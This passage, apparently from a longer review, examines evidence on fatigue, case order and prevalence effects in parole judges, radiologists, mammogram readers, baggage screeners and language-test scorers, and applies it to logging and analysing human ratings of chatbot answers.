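Critics still thought the effect was too large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% equals 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, considered the parole effect too big for any psychological mechanism. He argued that if hunger were that powerful, society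 would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". The implausible size of the effect is a good reason to look for another cause, though it doesn't show what that cause is.

### Prisoners without lawyers

The fatigue explanation requires that prisoners at the end of a session had cases as strong as those at the beginning, and Danziger and colleagues had reasons to think they did. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case. The order of cases depended on when the prisoners' attorneys arrived, and the attorneys waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. None of the 23 attorneys who answered a survey named the order of cases as an influence on rulings. Neither the seriousness of the crime nor the prisoner's record was consistently related to the order.

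Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, checked this by examining the data, collecting 227 further decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewing participants, including three attorneys and a parole judge. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within a session. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

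If every session put all the represented prisoners first, this difference alone would make the success rate fall by 20 points. That is just under half of a 45-point fall. Lawyers with several clients might also have presented their strongest cases first, which would make the fall steeper.

In their *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger and colleagues stood by their conclusion. They reported that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation, and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), Chatziathanasiou points out that the reply had data on the prisoners' prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. It also did not report how much the effect shrank after controlling for lawyers, which matters because a trend can remain statistically significant after losing most of its size. Chan,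 by contrast, showed that patients who arrived late in a shift differed only slightly from earlier ones.

### A judge who plans her breaks

Glöckner showed that a judge who is never tired could produce a similar pattern by managing her time sensibly. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Sessions were limited to 60 minutes. If the next case would overrun, the judge took her break and heard that case first in the next session.

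Suppose a judge has five minutes left in a session. Only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Allowing for how common each kind is, about 13% of the cases she can still hear are favourable, compared with 36% of all cases. The longer cases she puts off are more often favourable, so they raise the success rate at the start of the next session. She only has to guess roughly how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, and doesn't need any idea of how she will rule.

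The fall disappears if the judge doesn't make that guess, but takes whatever case comes next and stops once the hour has passed. Whether the session reaches a twelfth case then depends on how long the first eleven took, not on the merits of the twelfth. But Glöckner found that a fall of roughly 15 points came back when he dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original graph did, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before. Time is more likely to run out during a long case, and favourable rulings take longer, so dropping the last cases removes more of the favourable ones.

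Glöckner claims to explain only part of the pattern, estimating that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. His simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the real data. He finds the high rate at the start of the day especially hard to explain, because judges seem unlikely to carry a case over to another day. Danziger and colleagues, who were not allowed to share their data with him for a direct test, maintain that the judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner's simulation gives good reason to think that the original study overstated the effect of fatigue, but it cannot show that fatigue had no effect.

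### New rulings from the same boards

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied the same setting with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The team analysed 804 parole rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, including the last cases of each session. The success rate fell from about 60% to about 30%, roughly half the fall in the original graph. With controls for the judge, the session, the day of the week and the prisoner's characteristics, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places.

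Differences in legal representation explain little of this smaller fall. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about 3 points. The fall also appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

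Glöckner's explanation did not fit the new data well either. If judges had pushed long cases to the start of the next session, early cases would have taken longer, but case length hardly changed with position. The fall remained when Meier and colleagues left out the last case of each session or the last five minutes. It shrank but did not disappear when they left out the first three or last three cases.

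The order of cases is still a weakness. In the 2011 study it followed the arrival of attorneys, whereas Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the Prison Service set it at random. A random order would not have put so many prisoners with lawyers near the front, since the gap of 17 points is about four times its standard error. Something else must have affected the order, and it may have created other differences between earlier and later cases. But the 11 other characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked were balanced, and they calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole fall in parole.

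For each place later in a session that prisoners appeared, they were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release reduces reoffending, and that prisoners heard late were harmed by being refused it. But the same pattern would appear if prisoners who were more likely to reoffend tended to come last, so these outcomes don't show which explanation is right.

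Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues that found the opposite pattern among asylum judges, who decide up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. They also cite a 2017 reanalysis of the original parole data by Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, who reproduced the main pattern but found that it did not entirely fit their model of judges falling back on the status quo. A moderate decline within sessions therefore seems likely on these two parole boards, but its cause is uncertain, and it is a poor guide to what other judges do. Chatziathanasiou objects that writers on AI in law nevertheless cite the 2011 result as common knowledge to argue that human judges are biased enough to need automated aids.

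### How an unchanging judge can seem to tire

An example shows how convincing the effect of case order can be. A judge grants 60% of strong requests and 10% of weak ones, at any hour. Each session has six cases, and a clerk lists the strong ones first. Sessions with two, three and four strong cases are equally common. The table gives the success rate at each place in the session, averaged over many sessions.

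| Place in the session | Share of strong cases | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 43% |
| 4 | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% |

The judge grants 35% of requests overall, close to the 36% in the parole study. Her approval rate falls gradually because the number of strong cases varies from session to session. It returns to 60% after each break because the clerk's next list also begins with strong cases. An analyst who saw only the last column would find the decline and recovery expected from fatigue.

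If the records show accurately which requests were strong, the analyst can compare equally strong requests, and the decline disappears. Suppose instead that each case has only an 80% chance of being classified correctly. The first case is always strong and the last is always weak, however they are recorded, so among the cases recorded as strong, the judge still grants 60% in first place and 10% in last place. Controlling for this record removes none of the difference between the two ends of the session. Glöckner makes the same general point about the parole data, where categories such as the severity of the crime were rough.

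### What a log of ratings has to record

The same thing can happen in rating work. A rater who skips a long pair of chatbot answers just before lunch, and returns to it afterwards, is doing what Glöckner's judge did. If the log contains only completed ratings in order of completion, nobody can detect this later. To rule it out, the log needs to include:

- The queue as it stood before the session began, and the rule that set its order. Otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether a coordinator held back the difficult items.
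- The time at which the rater opened each item and the time of the decision. A difference in length between the two kinds of decision is what makes Glöckner's artefact possible.
- The start and end of each session, the scheduled end of the shift, and whether the rater chose when to take a break.
- Every item that the rater skipped, postponed, passed to somebody else or left unfinished, with its original place in the queue and the place where it finally received a rating.
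- Facts about each item that were fixed before anyone rated it, such as its length, its topic and the system that produced it.
- The rating of the item just before, because food inspectors' experience suggests that one result can affect the next.

The analyst should then group items by their original place in the queue, including items the rater put off. A random order breaks the link between place and difficulty, but only if skipped items stay in the analysis. Where the order cannot be random, several raters can judge the same items at different points in their shifts, so that the analyst can compare ratings of the same item. This works better for stored text than for restaurants, because a kitchen may be cleaner on the next visit.

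## Mammogram readers, radiologists and baggage screeners

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners look through long series of images for something that is usually absent. About one in a hundred women screened in England turns out to have breast cancer, and very few cabin bags contain a weapon. A mammogram reader who assumes the next image is clear will nearly always be right, whereas the parole judges, who granted about a third of requests, could not assume the answer to the next one. Reviewers who check mostly harmless text or code are in the same position as the mammogram reader.

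### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect can look like fatigue. In their 2014 reanalysis of radiology experiments, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe baggage-search tests in which participants missed more of the targets and raised fewer false alarms when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Radiologists have shown the same effect when searching for lung nodules and blood clots, although one study that varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% found no difference.

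Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who ran several of the baggage experiments, explains the effect with two thresholds. A searcher examines one suspicious spot after another and reports a target if the evidence passes the first threshold. The second threshold determines when they give up and move on to the next image. After many images without a target, the searcher expects another, so they demand more evidence and stop looking sooner.

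This can happen to somebody who is wide awake. Take the alert reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 2.56. If a share *p* of items is bad, the criterion that gives the fewest errors in total is

d′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′

and it rises steeply as bad items become rare.

| Share of bad items | Criterion with the fewest errors | Bad items caught | Good items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
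| 5% | 2.43 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.08 | 30% | 0.1% |

Missing seven bad items in ten is sensible only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion in the last row goes back to 1.28. Reviewers don't do this calculation, but they may drift towards the strict criterion because false alarms bring complaints at once, while misses often stay hidden.

Unlike fatigue, the prevalence effect depends on how often the person has been seeing targets, so a break should not remove it. Short bursts of images with many targets restored detection in Wolfe's experiments. In one of those experiments, novices missed more targets as the session went on when 2% of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. A fall in detection over a session is therefore weak evidence of tiredness unless the researchers also varied how common the targets were.

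### Before and after a day of reading

The best-known experiments on tired radiologists avoid this problem by making about half the cases abnormal. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) tested 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in the specialty). Each looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations before and after a day of clinical reading.

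The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen examination with a fracture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, the average fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after, a loss of 0.033, or 3.7% of the starting value. Readers ranked the wrong examination as more suspicious in 14.8% of such pairs after work, compared with 11.5% before. In a later review, *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, Krupinski (2014) puts the loss in AUC at 4% or more. Neither percentage measures the increase in missed fractures.

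AUC is measured across every possible criterion, so a reader who only became stricter would keep the same AUC. The fall therefore suggests that readers became worse at telling fractures from healthy bone. If the suspicion scores follow normal curves of equal width, d′ dropped from about 1.7 to 1.5. Readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain after work, but Krupinski and colleagues did not test whether the most tired readers lost the most accuracy. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that the fall was larger among residents than among qualified radiologists.

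Experience also mattered in the next experiment. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell had 44 readers search chest CT scans for lung nodules before and after work. Overall accuracy was lower after work, and search time did not change. Residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report no such difference among the qualified radiologists. In a third experiment, 20 radiologists who had already worked eight hours detected major fractures on CT as well as 20 rested readers from earlier studies (AUC 0.945 and 0.944). Comparing different people is a weaker test than comparing the same people twice, but the three experiments together suggest that an ordinary working day has little effect on qualified radiologists' accuracy.

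Night work seems to reduce accuracy more than day work. Hanna and colleagues (2018) gave 12 radiologists and residents 20 bone X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give an accuracy of 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift. Because the shifts were equally long, lost sleep or the hour of the day is a better explanation than hours worked. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025) report in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* that readers also took longer after the night shift, at 35.9 seconds per case compared with 24.8, which suggests they were not rushing to get home. However, the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain because the study had so few readers and only five normal X-rays in the set.

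Accuracy can also change within one test. In the 2014 reanalysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined how performance changed from the first case to the last in six earlier experiments, including Krupinski's bone and nodule tests. They combined two mammogram studies, leaving five sets of results. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Images read in one session | Abnormal cases caught (percentage points) | Normal cases passed (percentage points) |
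|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-ray examinations | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

The fall of 41 points over a hundred CT scans is about ten times the loss that residents showed after a whole day's work. The scans appeared at a fixed scrolling speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one. Half of the scans contained a nodule, so the fall cannot be explained by nodules being rare in the test. But the researchers used only a few case orders, so the later scans may have been harder. None of the six experiments was designed to measure change within a session. The results give reason to suspect that long, machine-paced sessions worsen readers' performance, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a hospital.

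### Errors by hour and at night

Hospital records cover far more cases. One widely quoted finding is that radiologists' errors occur on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peak between 10 and 12 hours. Aquino and colleagues attribute the finding to *Effect of shift, schedule, and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018), in which Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million examinations.

The average time of error doesn't show whether radiologists made more errors per case late in the shift, because nobody has divided the errors in each hour by the cases read in that hour. Aquino and colleagues give no hourly case counts for the peak either. A radiologist who reads 10 cases an hour early in the shift and 20 an hour late will make twice as many errors per hour late, even at the same rate per case. The errors do skew late, since evenly spread errors would fall on average at the shift's midpoint,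 and 8.97 hours is the midpoint of an 18-hour shift. Radiologists either made more errors per case later on or read more cases then.

Hanna and colleagues also found more major discrepancies (serious disagreements between the first reading and a later one) in shifts that were longer or had more cases. More cases give more chances for error, so a higher count in busy shifts is not by itself evidence of fatigue. A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues accounted for this by dividing the number of discrepancies by the number of cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that it covered 8,062 images read by ten residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies affected 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. This is better evidence of a decline late in the shift, but it doesn't show whether the cause was tiredness or the wish to leave.

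The day and night figures come from *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (2023) by Zhou, Hanna and colleagues. They are percentages of examinations, so they account for the number of cases read.

| Type of examination | Day | Evening | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ultrasound and CT | 0.13% | not given by Aquino and colleagues | 0.14% |
| CT of blood vessels, and MRI | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.23% |

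In the first row, the rate of major discrepancies is higher at night by one per 10,000 examinations. Such a small gap can be statistically significant only because the number of examinations is very large. In the second row, the night rate is higher by eight per 10,000, an increase of about half. But night-time patients are more often emergencies, and comparing times of day doesn't show how long the radiologists had been working, since someone reading scans at 3 a.m. may have just started a shift or be about to finish one.

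Several other studies found no increase at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,338 emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote at a hospital in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of reports from day shifts and 21.9% from night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. They also corrected a smaller share of reports from the later part of a shift than from the earlier part (22.2% compared with 28.9% by day, and 19.0% compared with 22.9% at night).

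Wu and colleagues point to a lighter workload later in the night, when the juniors' load fell from about 30 reports an hour to about 10. The hospital's rules also guarantee at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Both would reduce fatigue, so the same radiologists might still do worse on a busy night after a working day. Corrections may also have fallen because the seniors made them during their own shifts and let more errors through as they tired. Two other seniors later reviewed the corrections, but only to remove changes that were purely about wording.

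A Finnish study was too small to show whether errors increase on later shifts. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts across 1,006 X-rays. The published tables had swapped the share of abnormal X-rays caught with the share of normal ones passed. The *Correction* (2024) reports that readers caught 89% of abnormal X-rays by day and 84% in the evening and at night. About 41% of the X-rays were abnormal, so each percentage is based on roughly 200 cases, and the data are compatible with anything from no decline to a fall of more than ten points.

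Other results are mixed. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* reports that workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, with no significant change in the accuracy of radiographers' first readings. Aquino and colleagues cite a study of pediatric radiologists by Sammer and colleagues. In that study, peers identified the most learning opportunities in reports from between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., and the fewest in those from between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although the night readers had the most cases per hour. People who choose night work may tolerate it better than people tested after a single night.

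### The mammogram reading-order trial

The largest experiment on declining attention in real work took advantage of how England screens for breast cancer. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel usually settles disagreements. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol, explains that readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break. Both readers normally follow the same order, so if both lose concentration towards the end, the same women get two poor readings.

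Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the second reader read the women's mammograms in reverse order in half of the batches, so that those who came last for one reader came first for the other. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 centres and 360 readers, with more than 37,000 batches according to Health Imaging.

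Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06), where 1 means no effect. Readers recalled 4.14% of women for further tests with the reversed order and 4.17% with the usual one, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48% respectively (HealthManagement, 2016). The researchers also saw no fall in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch.

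The comparison between the two orders is a weaker test of attention than the trial's size suggests, because double reading hides most of a moderate decline in either order. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, the two readers' misses are independent, and a flag from either is enough. In the usual order, the pair misses 1% of cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. When one reader reverses the order, the pair misses 2% throughout. Detection rises from 97.5% to 98%, a ratio of 1.005, which is far too small for even this trial to detect. For the ratio to reach the upper end of the confidence interval, each reader's catch rate would have to fall from 95% to about 62%.

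The trend within each reader's session is therefore more informative. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to track readers as they examined mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. This took most readers over two hours.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
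|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no significant change in the number of cancers they found. Recall fell in the same way whether readers took the batch forwards or backwards, so it did not fall because women with suspicious mammograms came first. This rules out the kind of case-order problem that affects the parole study.

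But the estimate for cancer detection is compatible with a larger decline than the paper's conclusion suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women. That adds up to a fall of about 4% over 100 women and about 8% over 200, with a confidence interval for the latter from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists in Norway, is usually contrasted with the English study. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that cancer detection in Norway fell by a statistically significant 5% over the first 100 cases, close to the English estimate of 4%. The studies disagree more about whether the change could be due to chance than about its size, though the Norwegian data don't show whether radiologists put difficult cases aside for later. By the hundredth case, readers in Norway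 found 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women, or 50 fewer false recalls for each additional cancer missed.

A stricter criterion fits both sets of results better than failing eyesight or attention does. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that, as in the prevalence effect, a reader who has seen dozens of clear mammograms searches for less time and wants more evidence before recalling a woman. English readers start from a cautious criterion, so becoming somewhat stricter mainly spares healthy women from recall. This would be a vigilance decrement under the broader definition in the 2014 reanalysis, but the 2024 paper counts only a fall in detection and so reports none.

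Breaks mainly led to more false alarms, which is not what one would expect from fatigue. Readers had a higher recall rate after a pause of 20 minutes or more, and it was higher still, at about 5%, at the start of a working day, but they did not find significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers decide when to stop, in uninterrupted sessions of up to 200 women or several in a row.

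This advice may not suit other raters. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, they set their own pace, and the image stays on the screen until they decide. They can also stop when they feel tired, so those who reach a two-hundredth case usually felt able to continue. The trial covered sessions of an hour or two and did not test the tenth hour of a shift. Its results are therefore compatible with Krupinski's finding that a day's work slightly reduces accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that, in a subset of the trial data, women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled, with no significant change in cancer detection.

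### Longer stints at airport X-ray machines

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes how airport screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and decide whether it is harmless or needs a further search. European regulations limit continuous viewing, with breaks every 20 to 30 minutes, on the assumption that attention fades quickly. British guidance for cervical screening, where staff search for abnormal cells, recommends a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that such limits rest largely on laboratory studies in which participants knew that nothing dangerous could get through.

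Buser and colleagues tested the airport limit in a four-month field study. One group of screeners worked the usual 20 minutes at a time, while the other could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they chose. The software added images of simulated weapons to real bags, which is normal practice at airports and works like the check items described earlier. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the groups in the share of simulated weapons they detected.

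Detection declined over time when bags came at a high rate, but there was little sign of a decline at low and medium rates. The 20-minute limit may therefore be useful only when the checkpoint is busy. With only 22 screeners, though, the study could easily have missed a modest decline at the lower rates. Screeners were also free to stop, which protected the longer stints from the worst effects of tiredness, and they said they felt more engaged when they had this freedom. A fixed 60-minute stint might give a different result.

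Simulated threats also make targets more common, which should reduce the prevalence effect. A screener who finds several fake guns in a week has a reason to keep looking, so detection of simulated threats may overstate how well the same person would find a real one. In an undercover operation that CBS News reported in 2017, American screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. That figure doesn't account for how long the screeners had been working, so it isn't evidence that their stints were too long.

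## Scorers of language tests

Language tests ask candidates to write or speak freely, and trained people score the answers against a written scale, often for a whole working day. Scorers have to give every answer a mark, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners can pass most images as clear. Their work is closer to scoring chatbot answers than any of the jobs described so far. Testing organisations also mix check items into the ordinary work, so they can measure accuracy directly.

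### Shorter shifts and shorter sessions

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four schedules that differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters scored without a break. The 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks from the TOEFL iBT, an English test for people who want to study abroad. Of these answers, 5,446 were check items.

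Accuracy was high overall. On average, raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent than those with longer ones. Raters who scored for six hours, in three two-hour sessions, were more accurate and consistent than the other three groups. Huang (2023), in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, adds that longer scoring periods lowered quality even when raters had brief breaks. In a follow-up survey, most raters reported low confidence in their scores and a loss of concentration later in the session.

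Fatigue explains these results better than pressure to leave on time. Dividing the same hours into more sessions gives raters more rest but doesn't bring the end of the shift any closer. Pressure to leave should, if anything, make short shifts look worse, because the last hour is a larger part of them.

The comparison is between different people, though, so it is valid only if the four groups were equally good at scoring to begin with. The abstract ranks the schedules but doesn't give the differences in score points, which a manager needs to decide whether a shorter shift is worth the cost of hiring more raters.

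Even with so many check items, hourly estimates of accuracy would be rough. If the groups were equal in size and each check item was scored once, a six-hour schedule would have about 230 check scores per hour. If three-quarters of scores were exactly right in the first hour, comparing the first and last hours would reliably detect only a fall of roughly 12 percentage points or more.

### Essays marked in one sitting

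Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, report a much larger change in a much smaller study. Four experienced teachers in Iran each marked the same 28 essays in about three hours, without a break. The researchers had chosen 28 learners of English of similar ability from a group of 60, and all the essays were on the same question about homeschooling. The teachers gave each essay a score from 0 to 9 and wrote comments on it. Two teachers marked the essays in order from 1 to 28, and the other two in reverse.

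| Group of four essays | Mean score | Comments per essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 5.19 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 4.84 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 4.97 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 6.72 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 5.66 | 15.6 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 14.3 |

Mahshanian and Shahnazari conclude that tired raters write fewer comments and become more lenient. In interviews, all four teachers said they had scored faster than normal because they were tired. Three said they had become more generous, but the interviewer had asked directly whether fatigue made them more lenient.

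The paper defines the groups inconsistently. It describes group 1 both as the first four essays that each teacher scored and as essays 1 to 4, which two of the teachers scored last. If the groups follow the essay numbers, groups 1 and 7 each combine two teachers' earliest scores with the other two teachers' latest. Fatigue would then affect both groups equally, and the whole rise of 2.3 points must come from differences between the essays. If the groups follow the order of scoring, groups 1 and 7 contain the same eight essays, so the whole rise must come from a change in how the teachers scored.

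Even if the groups follow the order of scoring, the rise in scores is oddly uneven. Groups 3 and 5 would then share one set of essays, and groups 2 and 6 another. Scores rose by 1.9 points between groups 3 and 5 but by only 0.5 between groups 2 and 6, which are twice as far apart. The number of comments per essay changed more as fatigue would predict, falling by 2.5 between groups 3 and 5, 2.7 between groups 2 and 6, and 7.3 between groups 1 and 7.

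Mahshanian and Shahnazari recommend a break after 12 essays because the number of comments did not fall significantly before then. But given the spread they report, the fall from 21.6 to 18.3 comments after the first four essays is already too large to attribute to chance. Four essays took less than half an hour, which is early for tiredness. The teachers may instead have stopped repeating the same remarks about essays on the same topic.

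Growing used to errors could also make markers lenient. Mahshanian and Shahnazari cite linguistic research, including Sprouse (2007), in which people who repeatedly judged some unacceptable sentences over days or weeks began to find them more acceptable. Something similar might happen to a teacher who has just read twenty learners' essays. Nobody had established correct scores for these essays, so the generous scores given late could have been the accurate ones.

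*Raters' fatigue and their comments during scoring writing essays*, an earlier paper by Mahshanian, Eslami Rasekh and Ketabi (2017), does not add independent evidence because it apparently reports the same marking session. It describes four teachers of the same ages and experience, who marked 28 essays on the same topic in the same order.

In *Marker 'fatigue' and marking reliability in Hong Kong's Language Proficiency Assessment*, Drave (2011) found some evidence that people marking on computers got tired, but no concrete evidence that their marking got worse. According to Mahshanian and Shahnazari, the study followed three markers over four hours. A study that small could easily have missed a moderate decline.

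### Accuracy over days and weeks

The largest study of scoring accuracy found no average decline. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to check items, which were short written answers from American schoolchildren's English tests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from experts' scores by about 0.16 points on average. This difference hardly changed over time, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of much more than 0.01 points over 25 days. Individual raters' accuracy, however, varied considerably from day to day.

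However, Palermo measured time in days, so the result would not show whether raters got worse every afternoon and recovered overnight. Supervisors also used the check items, which made up 5% of the work, to find struggling raters and give them feedback. The study therefore shows that closely monitored raters can stay accurate for weeks.

Evening raters were less accurate than day raters by 0.012 points, or about one extra one-point error in every 80 answers. Their shifts were shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5), so time spent scoring is unlikely to be the cause. They may have come from another job, or different people may choose evening work. Raters could also pick a shift in any of four time zones, from the US East Coast to Hawaii, wherever they lived, so an "evening" shift was not always in the evening for the person working it.

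Long breaks from scoring may also reduce accuracy. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, studied raters of essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Raters were less accurate in live scoring the more days they had spent away from it. Rest should relieve fatigue, so the raters had probably forgotten how to apply the scale, though people who score only occasionally may also be less accurate for other reasons.

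In an explainer on models of human memory, ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, describes forgetting as exponential decay, with most of the loss soon after practice stops. If raters forget this way, they lose more accuracy in their first week away than in their fourth.

To guard against forgetting, testing organisations use calibration, in which raters score a set of answers with known scores before they start work. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied 46 raters and found that the effect of calibration lasted at least three scoring days, so raters may not need to repeat it daily. A manager who spreads shifts further apart to reduce tiredness may need to add calibration.

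Examiners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland mark for two to three weeks after a meeting that sets a common standard. *Marking consistency over time*, from the exam board AQA, reports that senior examiners and exam board staff believe marking becomes less accurate as time passes after the meeting and the deadline approaches. The research it discusses found that markers' leniency stayed fairly stable. Both could be true, because markers can make more random errors without becoming more lenient or severe.

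### Separating a stricter rater from weaker answers

If scores fall late in a shift, the rater may have become stricter or the later answers may be worse. Huang's statistical model separates these by giving each rater a severity that can change with the number of answers scored. In simplified notation, it is

log(*P*ⱼ / *P*ⱼ₋₁) = α(θ − βⱼ − δ)

where *P*ⱼ is the chance that the answer receives score *j*, θ is the candidate's ability, and βⱼ is how hard it is to get score *j* rather than the one below. The rater's severity is δ, and α measures how closely the scoring criterion tracks ability. Severity stays constant up to a change point, which can differ between raters. After that, it rises or falls by a fixed amount, γ, with every answer.

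Huang gives the example of a rater who has 100 answers to score, a starting severity of 1 and a change point after 70 answers. If γ is 0.02, severity rises to 1.02 for the 71st answer and 1.60 for the last. If α is 1, an answer that had an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores at the starting severity would have about a 35% chance at the final severity.

The model can separate changes in a rater's severity from differences in the quality of the answers if different raters score the same answers at different points in their work. Suppose Ann scores a batch last and Ben scores the same batch first. If Ann's scores are lower than usual for her but Ben's are normal for him, she has probably become stricter, whereas if both sets are low, the answers are probably weak. In Huang's simulations, two of five raters scored each answer, and ignoring the changes in severity biased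 the estimates of candidates' ability.

But the model cannot show whether all raters became stricter together, because Huang fixes the average change across raters at zero, so check items are still needed for that. The model also allows only one change point, after which severity moves in a straight line, so it would fit poorly if raters recovered after each break. A second version lets a rater's severity vary randomly from answer to answer after the change point, which suits a tired rater who becomes erratic.

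In Palermo's data, differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%. The order of the answers therefore matters, as the order of cases did on the parole boards.

### Rescoring old answers

Testing organisations also look for drift by having raters rescore a sample of old answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that lower new scores do not necessarily mean raters have become stricter when the organisation chooses the sample according to the original scores.

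Rescoring old answers can make raters look stricter or more lenient than before even when their standards have not changed. Suppose raters give 1s and 2s equally often, and a second rater gives the same score as the first 80% of the time. The organisation rescores 100 old answers, of which 90 originally got a 2 and 10 got a 1. Eighteen of the 2s drop to a 1, and two of the 1s rise to a 2. The average falls from 1.90 to 1.74, so the raters look stricter. They would look more lenient if the sample consisted mostly of 1s.

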